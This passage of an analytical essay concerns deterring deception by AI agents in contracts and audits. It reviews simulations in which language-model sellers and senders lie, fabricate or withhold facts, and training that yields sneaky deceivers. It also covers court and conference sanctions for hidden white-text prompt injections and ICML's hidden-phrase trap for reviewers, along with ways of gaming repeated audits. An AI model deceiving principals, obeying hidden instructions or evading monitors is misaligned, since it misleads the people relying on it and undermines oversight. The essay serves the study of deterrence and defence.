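A seller that calculated perfectly could use the 7.5% allowance to mislead about 2% of buyers without penalty. When Yang and colleagues told the models to try this, the models lied far too much. Their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24–35% of buyers. These models could not easily exploit the allowance precisely, though none of them was among the strongest available in 2026.

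#### Did the penalty make sellers more honest?

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' business. To test whether it also changed what sellers wrote, Yang and colleagues compared penalised and unpenalised sellers that received the same neutral messages at the same times. The two groups lied at about the same rate, so the penalty alone had almost no effect on their honesty.

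Sellers lied much less when a drop in reputation triggered a different message that stayed in their instructions for the rest of the simulation. In the two models that lied most, the share of added claims that were false was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than among unpenalised sellers that received neutral messages. In the other two models, it was 17 and 34 points lower. When the message appeared only after each drop, sellers started lying again once their reputations recovered.

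Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the message never mentioned lying and sellers that lost no reputation continued to lie. But the message said that a recent change to the listing had reduced the seller's reputation and sales, and told the seller not to make that change again. The sellers may have been following that instruction. The neutral message contained no such instruction, so comparing the two messages can't rule this out. Yang and colleagues also report that when the message appeared every round, sellers became honest even if lying carried no penalty, as they would if they were obeying the message.

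A marketplace can warn sellers, but it can't make a seller's owner pass the warning on to the AI agent. An owner that profits from false claims has little reason to pass it on.

### Do AI agents respond to penalties as people and firms do?

The factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution after a letter told them about the new audits, and they had two years to adjust. The AI sellers had six rounds. Their prompts said that sales depended on reputation but not that false claims would lower it, so they may not have connected lost sales with their lies. When another version of the prompt explained the connection every round, many sellers mentioned it in their reasoning, but about half of the claims they added were still false, so understanding the penalty was not enough to stop the lying. The prompts also said that sellers would lose buyers if they left out an attractive feature that a rival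 advertised, and the continued lying may reflect how strongly that warning influenced them.

Other results suggest that AI agents sometimes respond to incentives. In the fishery, agents trained on bad data reported mostly real violators, whose overfishing reduced everyone's catch. The same kind of agent often filed false reports in the other two simulations, where removing any competitor helped it. However, agents didn't file more false reports when Ye and Steinhardt added competitors. They may have responded only to obvious advantages, or false reporting may have been worthwhile regardless of the number of competitors.

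Models can also receive penalties during training, as in the coding experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Training changes how a model tends to behave, whereas a fine after deployment may have no effect on a model that keeps no memory between contracts.

The valve contract should therefore impose penalties on whoever owns the supplier's AI agent. The owner loses money when the agent is caught, and the owner can change its instructions, replace the model or require a person to approve its submissions. The deterrence condition then applies to the owner, as it would if an employee had forged the certificate. Neither AI simulation included an owner who chose the agents' instructions and lost real money when they cheated. Such an owner might tell its agent to be honest, or might look for a model that lies better.

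## Experiments on withheld and complicated evidence

A supplier's owner may not need an agent that lies, because true evidence can mislead an auditor just as well if the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from missing or complicated files. Unravelling, in which the relying party comes to treat silence as bad news, works only if that party is sceptical enough. Laboratory experiments show how sceptical people are, and recent simulations test language models in similar positions.

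### How people judge silence and complexity

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders had good reason to stay silent and unravelling was incomplete.

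*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin 2022) describes a related experiment in which senders had to tell the truth but could make it hard to read. In each round, a sender saw a random whole number from 1 to 10 and showed the receiver either that number or a list of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then guessed the sender's number. Receivers wanted to guess accurately, while senders wanted them to guess high. After each round of the main sessions, both players learned the true number, the sender's choice and the guess.

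If receivers had treated long lists as bad news, only a sender whose total was 1 would have had a reason to use a long list. Yet even in the second half of the rounds, senders used five or fewer numbers less than half the time. They came to report totals of 8 or more simply and to hide totals of 3 or less in lists of at least 15 numbers. They also used such lists for about a third of the totals in between.

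Long lists were profitable because receivers guessed too high when the total was low or in the middle of the range. They still did so in the second half of the rounds, although they had seen the answer every time. Jin and colleagues point out that this differs from silence, which stops working once receivers get enough feedback.

Two mistakes could explain the high guesses. About 13% of participants were naive about complexity, meaning they overestimated the average total behind a complicated report. About 34% were overconfident, overestimating their own score on an arithmetic test. In a statistical model of the receivers, naivety alone didn't produce the high guesses for middle totals, but the two together did.

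An AI auditor could make both mistakes. Suppose half of all suppliers comply with the testing clause. A tenth of the compliant suppliers have tangled files, as do nine tenths of the rest, and the auditor misreads 20% of tangled files. When it concludes from a tangled file that the supplier complied, it has a 31% chance of being right. A naive auditor, which ignores what the tangle suggests about the supplier, would put that chance at 80%. An overconfident auditor, which takes the tangle into account but thinks it misreads only 2% of such files, would put it at 84%.

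A language model auditor with a calculator won't be fooled by a list of 20 numbers, but it may overestimate how well it has understood an archive that it finds hard to read. The buyer can measure this by testing the auditor on complicated files with known answers. A confidential auditor that deletes everything after each job gets no feedback on its past work, so the buyer would have to include the error rate in the auditor's instructions.

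People can also hide bad news by being vague. In *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann 2021), senders profited from vague messages because some receivers didn't consider why a message was vague. When messages had to be precise, they were easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything. A valve contract that requires exact pressures should therefore also specify what happens if the supplier gives none.

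### Language models with a limited checking budget

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play both sides of a richer game. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver could check half of these facts with tools, some of which were unreliable, and had to judge the rest from what the sender wrote. For example, a car buyer could check how complete the service record was but not how comfortable the ride felt.

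The sender chose which facts to state, and each claim lowered its score. It gained when the receiver rated some facts highly and others accurately. If an exact check contradicted any claim, the sender lost its whole reward for persuasion in that game. The receiver could make two to four checks in the small games and three to eight in the large ones, and each check lowered its score. Five models each played 90 games against every opponent at each game size.

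The table shows how they did as receivers in the small games. The payoff is roughly accuracy minus the cost of checks. The last two columns weight each fact by its importance. One gives the share of facts the sender stated truthfully but the receiver got wrong, and the other shows how far the receiver marked down facts the sender left out.

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Payoff | True claims disbelieved | Markdown for silence |
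|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The models were almost equally accurate but differed in how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent more than its accuracy was worth. GPT-5-mini spent the least but rejected more true claims than any other model, which would be a problem for an honest supplier.

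More detailed instructions partly corrected the overspending. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok which claims the best receiver in each game had tended to check and how much it had spent, and gave Grok a spending cap. Grok's payoff as a receiver rose by 6.5% in the large games, mainly because it spent less on checks, but by less than 1% in the small ones.

#### Fabrication

The penalty for a proven lie made lying less rewarding but did not stop it. In the small games, Kimi and Gemini fabricated checkable facts about equally, yet Kimi had the highest payoff of the five senders (0.53) and Gemini the lowest (0.43). GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever made a false claim and earned 0.47. In the large games, Kimi fabricated as much as before, but receivers caught it more often and Grok's payoff overtook Kimi's.

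Mahmud and colleagues then varied how much the receiver could check, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared, but Grok left out more of the unfavourable facts. GPT-5-mini was still most accurate in this last version, so the better checking was worthwhile. But Grok's deception became subtler, and a buyer that improves its forgery detection should likewise expect its supplier to shift from forging evidence to omitting unfavourable facts.

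#### Are AI verifiers more sceptical of silence than people?

These results give no reason to expect AI verifiers to penalize missing facts much. In the small games, the models marked down missing facts by only 0.03 to 0.10 in total. In the large games, senders left out between half and three quarters of the facts, weighted by importance, yet Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini hardly marked them down.

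Receivers weren't necessarily wrong to mark down unstated facts only slightly. Each claim cost the sender something, so a sender might leave out a favorable fact because stating it wasn't worth the cost. For some facts, the sender also wanted the receiver to be accurate, so silence about those facts wasn't necessarily a bad sign. Receivers were less accurate in the large games (0.75 to 0.77), but they also had twice as many facts to estimate, so silence may not be the cause.

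Mahmud and colleagues didn't test people, and their game differs too much from that of Jin and colleagues for a direct comparison. A fair test would put people and models in the same game, make disclosure free, and give both the same feedback. It should also include stronger models, since the five in this tournament are well behind the best of late 2026. Until someone runs such a test, the buyer shouldn't rely on an auditor's natural scepticism, but can instead write an adverse inference into the contract or the auditor's instructions.

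### Fixed forms and random spot checks

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, built such a rule into a simulated trading firm. GPT-4.1 played both the trader, who proposed positions, and the risk manager, who accepted or rejected them. About half of the proposals were within the firm's risk limits by a margin of 8% or less. The risk manager had to reject proposals like these if they came without claims in a fixed form, except for a few that looked clearly safe.

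The form had four items: the purpose of the trade, whether its risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes was within bounds, and the trader's confidence. The trader could add a short explanation. The risk manager then audited the form with probability q, comparing some or all of the claims with the true figures. Bańka and Chudziak ran 1,000 proposals in each setting.

| Audit rate (q) | Joint payoff with the form | Joint payoff without it |
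|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 1.54 | −0.07 |

With the form, the risk manager approved more than 96% of the borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without it, the approval rate fell from about 9% with no audits to zero when every proposal was audited. Fewer than 1% of the approved proposals in this test broke the firm's limits.

The collapse without the form is weak evidence of how language models treat silence, because the rule required the rejections. The experiment does show how much a form can help an honest claimant near the limit, such as a supplier whose valves hold 102 bar when the contract requires 100. But Bańka and Chudziak didn't test an ordinary written explanation with the same information, so the experiment doesn't show that the fixed format was responsible.

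They also conclude that random spot checks deter lying. In one test, audits checked one random claim instead of all four, and bad approvals stayed at about 1% or less. But no claim failed these audits, so they caught nobody. In the main test, approvals were just as safe without audits.

Their own deterrence condition gives another reason to doubt this conclusion. As in the inspection game, deterrence requires the chance of detection to be at least V / (V + L), where V is the trader's gain from a bad approval and L is its loss when caught. That threshold is one third in the standard setting (V = 1, L = 2) and two thirds in the high-temptation setting (V = 2, L = 1). The audit rate was 30% in both, so the chance of detection couldn't reach either threshold. A trader maximizing its expected payoff would have lied, yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals were bad. GPT-4.1 was probably just filling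 in the form honestly, and a supplier could choose an agent that doesn't.

### Gaming repeated audits

A company that reports regularly can also choose when to mislead and whom to count. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a score 12 times. The 12 rounds represent six years of the six-monthly reports that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires from very large online platforms.

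They tested five ways of gaming the reports against five monitoring rules. Three of the rules set only the audit dates: a single audit, an audit every third round, and four audits on random dates. The fourth required an audit every third round and also flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The fifth started with two audits and required one in every later round once a gap of more than four percentage points appeared.

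| What the company does | What caught it |
|---|---|
| Adds five points to every score | All five rules, at the first audit |
| Measures the score five ways and reports the best | Regular or random audits, usually within the first two |
| Reports the score from two rounds earlier | Regular audits, but slowly |
| Cuts the sample when results are bad, and adds five points | Only the minimum sample size |
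| Adds five points only in rounds without an audit | No rule if the company knew the dates; random audits if it didn't |

Cutting the sample works because the auditor has to allow for chance. For a reported score p from n cases, it flags a gap larger than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a score of 50%, that is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A five-point exaggeration is detectable in the larger sample but could be chance in the smaller one. More frequent audits don't help if each uses the small sample. The rule that escalates after a suspicious gap added audits in response to the five points, but none of them could rule out chance.

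A minimum sample size closes this gap, but a small honest company may not have 500 cases. For such a company, the rule should trigger a request for more evidence instead of a penalty.

Published audit dates are equally easy to exploit. A company that knew the first two dates of the escalating rule reported honestly on both, so the extra audits never started, and it exaggerated the other ten scores. When the auditor chose four random dates and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulated runs, even when the company guessed four dates and reported honestly on those. The company had only a 1 in 495 chance of guessing all four correctly. But a company that exaggerated only one of its 12 scores would escape four secret audits two times in three, so the auditor would still need a penalty to deter it.

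Repeated audits also raise the risk of a false alarm. An honest company with a 5% risk at each audit has about a 19% risk of at least one false alarm over four audits. Burnat and Davidson tried a stricter threshold that kept the overall risk to 6.5% or less. Under regular audits, it then took an average of 1.5 more rounds, or about nine months, to detect the company that reported its best measurement.

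The simulated companies followed fixed scripts, had no payoffs and involved no AI models. A regulator can therefore use the benchmark to find loopholes in a monitoring rule, but not to learn how often real companies use them or whether doing so is profitable.

### Training models to write answers that others can check

Developers can train models to be clear instead of trying to catch obfuscation. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an early attempt from OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school maths problems with known answers. They first trained a large model, the prover, solely to get the answers right. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

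They then added a much smaller model as a verifier and trained the two in alternating rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover received one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that did.

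Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the training used only an AI verifier. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the prover wrote before training, and more of them were correct. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

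The same training produced a better deceiver, whose sneaky solutions came to contain smaller and more isolated errors. People detected them less often, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A valve supplier with its own copy of the auditor could use the method to train an agent that writes misleading summaries.

A stronger verifier offers some protection. After the first round, no separately trained attacker fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within the time allowed. Some could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power until four rounds later. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict a similar model's mistakes more easily, although poor training settings might also explain the result. If they are right, the buyer should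 avoid an auditor built on the same model as the supplier's agent.

Later attempts to train models against each other have had mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues' coding model made fewer errors, but Guan and Hou's small debaters didn't reliably improve. School maths also avoids the obfuscated arguments problem, in which neither side can find the flaw in a long argument, because its solutions are short and someone knows the right answers. An auditor of valve records can't rely on short arguments or known answers.

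Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that restyling a paper changed the scores AI reviewers gave it, so presentation can sway an AI judge even when nobody has trained a model to exploit it. A harder test for the valve contract would scatter related records through a large archive, as with the misplaced calibration report, and measure whether the auditor connects them or at least lowers its confidence when it can't. The supplier's agent should be allowed to rearrange the archive after each failed attempt, since a real supplier could practice the same way against its own copy of the auditor.

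## What courts, conferences and regulators have punished

Courts have already dealt with attacks on AI tools, though much cruder ones than a carefully scattered archive. In most of these cases, somebody typed an instruction in white text on a white page. Penalties should deter overt attacks like this better than any other kind, and the rulings show how judges detect them and how heavily they punish them.

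### The labour court in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026, a labour judge in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers over text hidden in the petition that opened their client's case. The client, a farm machinery operator, was claiming about R$842,500 from his employer for overtime, hazard pay and other debts. The hidden text told AI systems to answer the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over such an attack.

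Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. Sagin, who chairs a state bar association's AI commission, says the judge revealed the text by changing its colour. According to the ruling, as reported in TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the labour courts' own AI tool, Galileu, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Both may be right, since Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* describes an alert followed by a human check.

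The judge could have fined the lawyers up to 20% of the value of the claim. He chose 10%, about R$84,250 (US$16,000), and made them jointly liable. The attack was serious, but it had done no concrete harm because the employer never filed a defence. He held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI system read it. The client paid nothing because he hadn't drafted the petition, and he won part of his claim. Two days after the ruling, the state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*.

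The lawyers deny bad faith. They told the press that they wanted to protect their client from AI and that the text was meant for the employer's lawyers, not the judge. The wording suggests that the employer's lawyers were the target, because answering a petition is their job, but sabotaging an opponent's software is hardly more honest than sabotaging a court's. The lawyers said they would appeal, and in October 2026 Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reported that they still expected to overturn the fine.

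One of them also objected that she was a former partner of the other lawyer, worked in different areas of law, and had no access to the case file before the ruling. If that is true, the joint fine punished someone who could not have stopped the attack.

A fine of 10% of the claim is not very large by the standard of the deterrence condition. If half of all hidden instructions are discovered, the expected fine is 5% of the claim, so a party that keeps all its winnings still profits from any instruction that raises its chance of winning by more than five percentage points. Lawyers who receive 30% of the winnings need a rise of about 17 points to profit. The suspension and the publicity probably matter more to a lawyer than the fine.

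### A motion in Connecticut

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in Connecticut Superior Court. It included an instruction, in tiny white type, for any AI model reading it to agree with the filing. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that the judge, Walter Spader, noticed odd white space while reading the docket on paper. They describe his decision as apparently the first in the United States to sanction this kind of attack on a court.

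Before imposing any sanction, Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself, according to EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026). Elliott then hid more text in his next filings, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon. On 6 August, Spader barred him from filing electronically and required him to bring paper copies to the court. Elliott paid no fine, and his lawsuit could continue. He told 404 Media that the sanction was unfair, but its article, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, mentions no appeal.

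The sanction has a practical advantage because white text disappears when printed. Elliott pointed out that pale grey text could survive printing and scanning, but a clerk would be more likely to see it.

Elliott argued in his defence that he had been auditing the court's systems to find out whether it used AI. The court did not use AI, so his instruction could not have worked. Spader sanctioned the attempt anyway, reasoning that a concealed falsehood is improper even if its target never reads it. The Brazilian judge took the same view. Punishing attempts makes deterrence considerably stronger. If courts punished only successful attacks, a more robust verifier would reduce the attacker's risk of punishment along with its chance of success. Punishing attempts keeps that risk in place, so a more robust verifier strengthens deterrence without this drawback.

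Even where a court uses AI, a hidden instruction like Elliott's may fail. In a single informal test, 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, which produced a ruling against Elliott and, when asked, a statement that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it.

The decision also had to deal with a gap in the rules. In June 2026, Connecticut had adopted a rule requiring people to verify an AI tool's output before filing it. Lee and Wood (2026) explain in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* that this rule covers unreliable output but not manipulation of the input. A hidden instruction also isn't a false statement, since an instruction is neither true nor false. Spader therefore relied on the more general duty of good-faith certification that comes with a court filing. He compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court, which the other side can't see or answer.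 A private contract may not come with equivalent general duties, so the safer course for the valve contract is an explicit clause against manipulating the auditor.

### What Brazil's courts found when they searched

In July 2026, Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), in *Prompt Injection*, knew of no published ruling besides the one from Parauapebas that had sanctioned this kind of attack. But in June, an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba had already refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 in another case, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). The first case at Brazil's Supreme Court followed in September. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed his "anguish", Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. Days later, one of the same justices fined another lawyer R$5,000, according to Maia (2026) in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso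 de prompt injection*. Rondônia Digital's *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados*, which also promotes a company's detection tool, lists several other cases.

| Court | Who paid | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | Two lawyers | 10% of the claim (R$84,250) |
| Local court, Paraíba | A lawyer | R$32,800 |
| Superior Court of Justice | A municipality | 10% of the claim |
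| Labour court, São Paulo | Two lawyers | Ten times the monthly minimum wage |
| Supreme Court, second case | A lawyer | R$5,000 |
| Supreme Court, first case | A lawyer | Twice the monthly minimum wage |

The largest of these known amounts is about 26 times the smallest, and the country's highest court imposed the two smallest fines. A flat fine of R$5,000 does little to deter an attack in a case worth millions. The courts also disagree about who should pay. The labour judge spared the client because the lawyers had written the petition, but the Superior Court of Justice fined the municipality whose attorney signed the appeal. Fining clients gives them a reason to supervise their lawyers, but a farm worker has little ability to do so compared with a municipality.

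In the second Supreme Court case, the justice rejected the lawyer's claim that he didn't know what the document contained. Rondônia Digital warns that a lawyer can unknowingly copy hidden commands from templates and other people's drafts. Holding lawyers responsible even when they didn't know about the commands gives them a reason to check, and checking is easy. Sagin notes that copying the whole document into a plain text editor reveals white text.

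The Superior Court of Justice, which has the last word on most non-constitutional questions, has gone furthest in looking for attacks. In May 2026, a group of lawyers told its judges about 11 decided criminal cases that showed signs of hidden commands. The court opened an inquiry on 20 May, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026), and said its AI system had safeguards that kept such commands from working. Sagin is more sceptical of Brazilian courts' defences in general. He argues that, based on the public documentation, these defences depend mainly on people reviewing the AI's output rather than on filters that clean the files.

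The court then searched almost six million filings. Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reported in November that the search had flagged 116 of them and that people had confirmed hidden commands in 40, or about one in 150,000 of the filings searched. Reviewers therefore confirmed only about a third of the flags, close to the share in the earlier example of 10,000 claimants. The human check was practical because 116 documents take very little time to read.

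The search is good evidence that overt attacks stay detectable long after they happen. A lawyer who hid a command in 2025, when few courts were looking for one, may now face a sanction for it. But a search finds only the kinds of concealment it was designed to recognise. White text is the simplest kind, but a lawyer can also hide commands in invisible characters or a file's metadata.

### ICML's rules for authors

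Scientific conferences faced the same problem slightly earlier. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. That month, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, declared that submitting such a paper was scientific misconduct. ICML's reviewers weren't supposed to let AI write their reviews, but it did not accept this as an excuse for hiding instructions. It compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is supposed to refuse it.

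ICML set a heavier penalty for 2026. Its *Peer-review Ethics* lets the organisers reject every paper by an author whose name appears on one with a hidden prompt, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". The organisers also keep a list of people who broke the ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask. Sharing the list turns a private penalty into a reputational one, as would happen if the valve buyer could tell the supplier's other customers about a forgery.

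Suppose each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance and a hidden prompt raises one paper's chance to 35%. If the organisers reject only that paper when they detect the prompt, its author gains on average from hiding it as long as the chance of detection is below about 29%. If they reject all ten of the author's papers, the author gains only if that chance is below about 4%. Rejecting all of an author's papers therefore deters authors with many submissions far more than those with one.

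Prolific authors often head research groups and may never have seen the line that a student added. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues acknowledge that the rule places extra responsibility on these leaders and urge them to check what they submit. The reasoning is similar to that for fining the owner of an AI agent, because the person with the most to lose can supervise the others. But a collaborator at another university may be unable to supervise the student, and can still lose ten honest papers because of what the student added.

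### ICML's trap for reviewers

ICML's largest published enforcement action in 2026 was against reviewers. The conference let them state a preference between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed it for limited purposes, and it did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the other policy. The organisers then put hidden instructions of their own into every paper.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the trap worked. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction telling any language model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. In advance tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person inspected each match in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. The organisers put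 the chance of wrongly flagging even one review covered by the ban at 0.0001.

The organisers found 795 reviews that showed AI use, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers submitted to the conference, and the organisers rejected 497 such papers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers because more than half of each one's reviews showed AI use.

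A submitted paper works like a bond in this system, since its authors forfeit it if their reviewer breaks the rules. The other 108 reviewers had no paper at stake, so they lost only their reviews, a much lighter penalty for the same violation.

This was an effective way of catching people, but it's hard to learn much about deterrence from it. At least 506 people broke an explicit promise despite the threat of rejection. We don't know how many others the threat stopped, because there was no comparable group of reviewers without it. The trap was also publicly known for almost the whole review period and was easy to evade. Some reviewers who heard about it may have decided to write their own reviews, while others may have deleted the instruction or reworded the AI's text. The organisers couldn't have told these reviews apart, because none of them would have contained the two phrases. They concede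 that the method may catch only the most careless users, who paste in a paper and copy out the answer.

The 1% figure understates the problem among reviewers who had promised not to use AI, because it is a share of all reviews, including those written under the policy that allowed AI. A lower figure next year would also be hard to interpret, because reviewers who expect a trap are better at avoiding it.

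Such traps can also cause false alarms. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid similar instructions in its papers in 2026. One reviewer found them in a paper and initially rejected it because he thought its authors had added them, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers, but that helps only if the reviewer asks. A buyer that plants errors to test its auditor should therefore keep a signed record of them, or an honest supplier may be blamed for them.

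### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved far more money than hidden text usually does, and it led to very large penalties. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with defeat devices, software that lowered emissions only during official tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

An outside research group started the investigation that exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road, in a project that cost less than $100,000. One of the two Volkswagens tested emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. After the engineers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. Californian and federal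 regulators kept testing, found that the problem remained, and threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. Volkswagen confessed to the regulators in early September 2015, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the violation public on 18 September.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. Including civil penalties, car buybacks and compensation, the scandal cost it more than €30 billion.

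Volkswagen had reason to expect a much smaller penalty than this when it decided to cheat, so its fraud doesn't show that a penalty of this size fails to deter. US law allowed up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the agency's first notice, but regulators had never imposed anything close to that. Volkswagen later argued in a German court that the largest previous fine of this type, which Hyundai and Kia paid in 2014, came to about $91 per car. At that rate, the fine for 482,000 cars would have been about $44 million, or about 1/400 of the legal maximum. The argument was self-serving, since Volkswagen was defending itself against investors who said it had hidden the risk from them. Still, a penalty that regulators never impose is a poor deterrent, and the deterrence condition should use the penalty a claimant expects.

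The chance of detection also looked small, because regulators did almost all their testing in laboratories, where the software worked as required. More laboratory tests would have found nothing. The engineers succeeded because they measured something the company hadn't prepared for, with equipment it didn't control.

The people who made the decisions also faced punishment, but much later. An American court sentenced one manager to seven years in prison in 2017. A German court convicted four former managers in 2025, ten years after the confession, and sent two of them to prison. Punishment this late may have done little to deter an engineer who expected to leave the company before it came.

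### Laws on false statements and refused access

Volkswagen gave regulators false results. Newer laws on AI and online platforms also set penalties for companies that refuse to hand over information.

| Law | Misleading information | Refused access or missing information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| EU Digital Services Act | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover for misleading answers to the Commission | Up to 1% for ignoring a formal request or refusing an inspection, and up to 6% for denying researchers data |
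| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document or report an incident |

Article 101 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission can require documents from these companies, evaluate a model itself, and demand access to it, including to its source code. Its power to fine them took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is the same whether a company gives false or incomplete information or refuses access to a model.

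Equal maximum fines for lying and refusing access favour lying, because a lie may go undetected. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine, at 3%, is €600 million. If it refuses access, the Commission knows at once and can fine it the full amount. If it sends a false document and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is only €120 million. To make the expected fines equal, the Commission would have to fine a refusal about a fifth as much as a proven lie. It can do this, since 3% is only an upper limit and the law requires it to consider how serious each violation is. But if fines for refusal were very low, companies with something to hide would simply refuse.

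Article 101 covers incomplete answers, so it applies to some omissions even when every statement in the answer is true. It doesn't mention answers that are complete but very hard to understand. A company that sends the Commission 100,000 disorganised pages in reply to a narrow question may well have met the literal terms of the request.

#### X and access for researchers

The clearest penalty for restricted access so far came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three violations. In one, X prohibited eligible researchers from collecting its public data and unnecessarily obstructed those who asked for it. The others concerned its paid "verified" badges and its public record of advertisements. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

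This case shows that regulators can punish access restriction without proving an intention to deceive, if the law already grants a right of access. The evidence was unusually easy to obtain because X had written the prohibition into its terms of service. A company that approved every application but took eight months over each would be harder to catch. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, so even this fairly simple case took two years, during which the researchers went without the data.

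The valve contract can copy the useful part of this law. If the contract lists the records that the auditor may see and sets a deadline for each, the buyer only has to prove that a record didn't arrive on time.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and build the most computationally demanding AI models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether the developer follows its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which reduces the risk of punishing an honest mistake.

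A fine of $1 million is small for the companies the law covers, at most 0.2% of their turnover. If the probability of detection is 20%, it deters only lies worth less than $200,000. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but most of the deterrence probably has to come from companies' concern for their reputation. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which should deter lying more than a slightly larger fine would, because it makes detection more likely.

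SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model or inspect a developer's files for compliance. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The full version is a weak form of the sealed record discussed earlier. In a dispute, a court could compare it with the published version, but nobody outside the company holds a fingerprint to prove that it is the original.

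### Destroyed evidence

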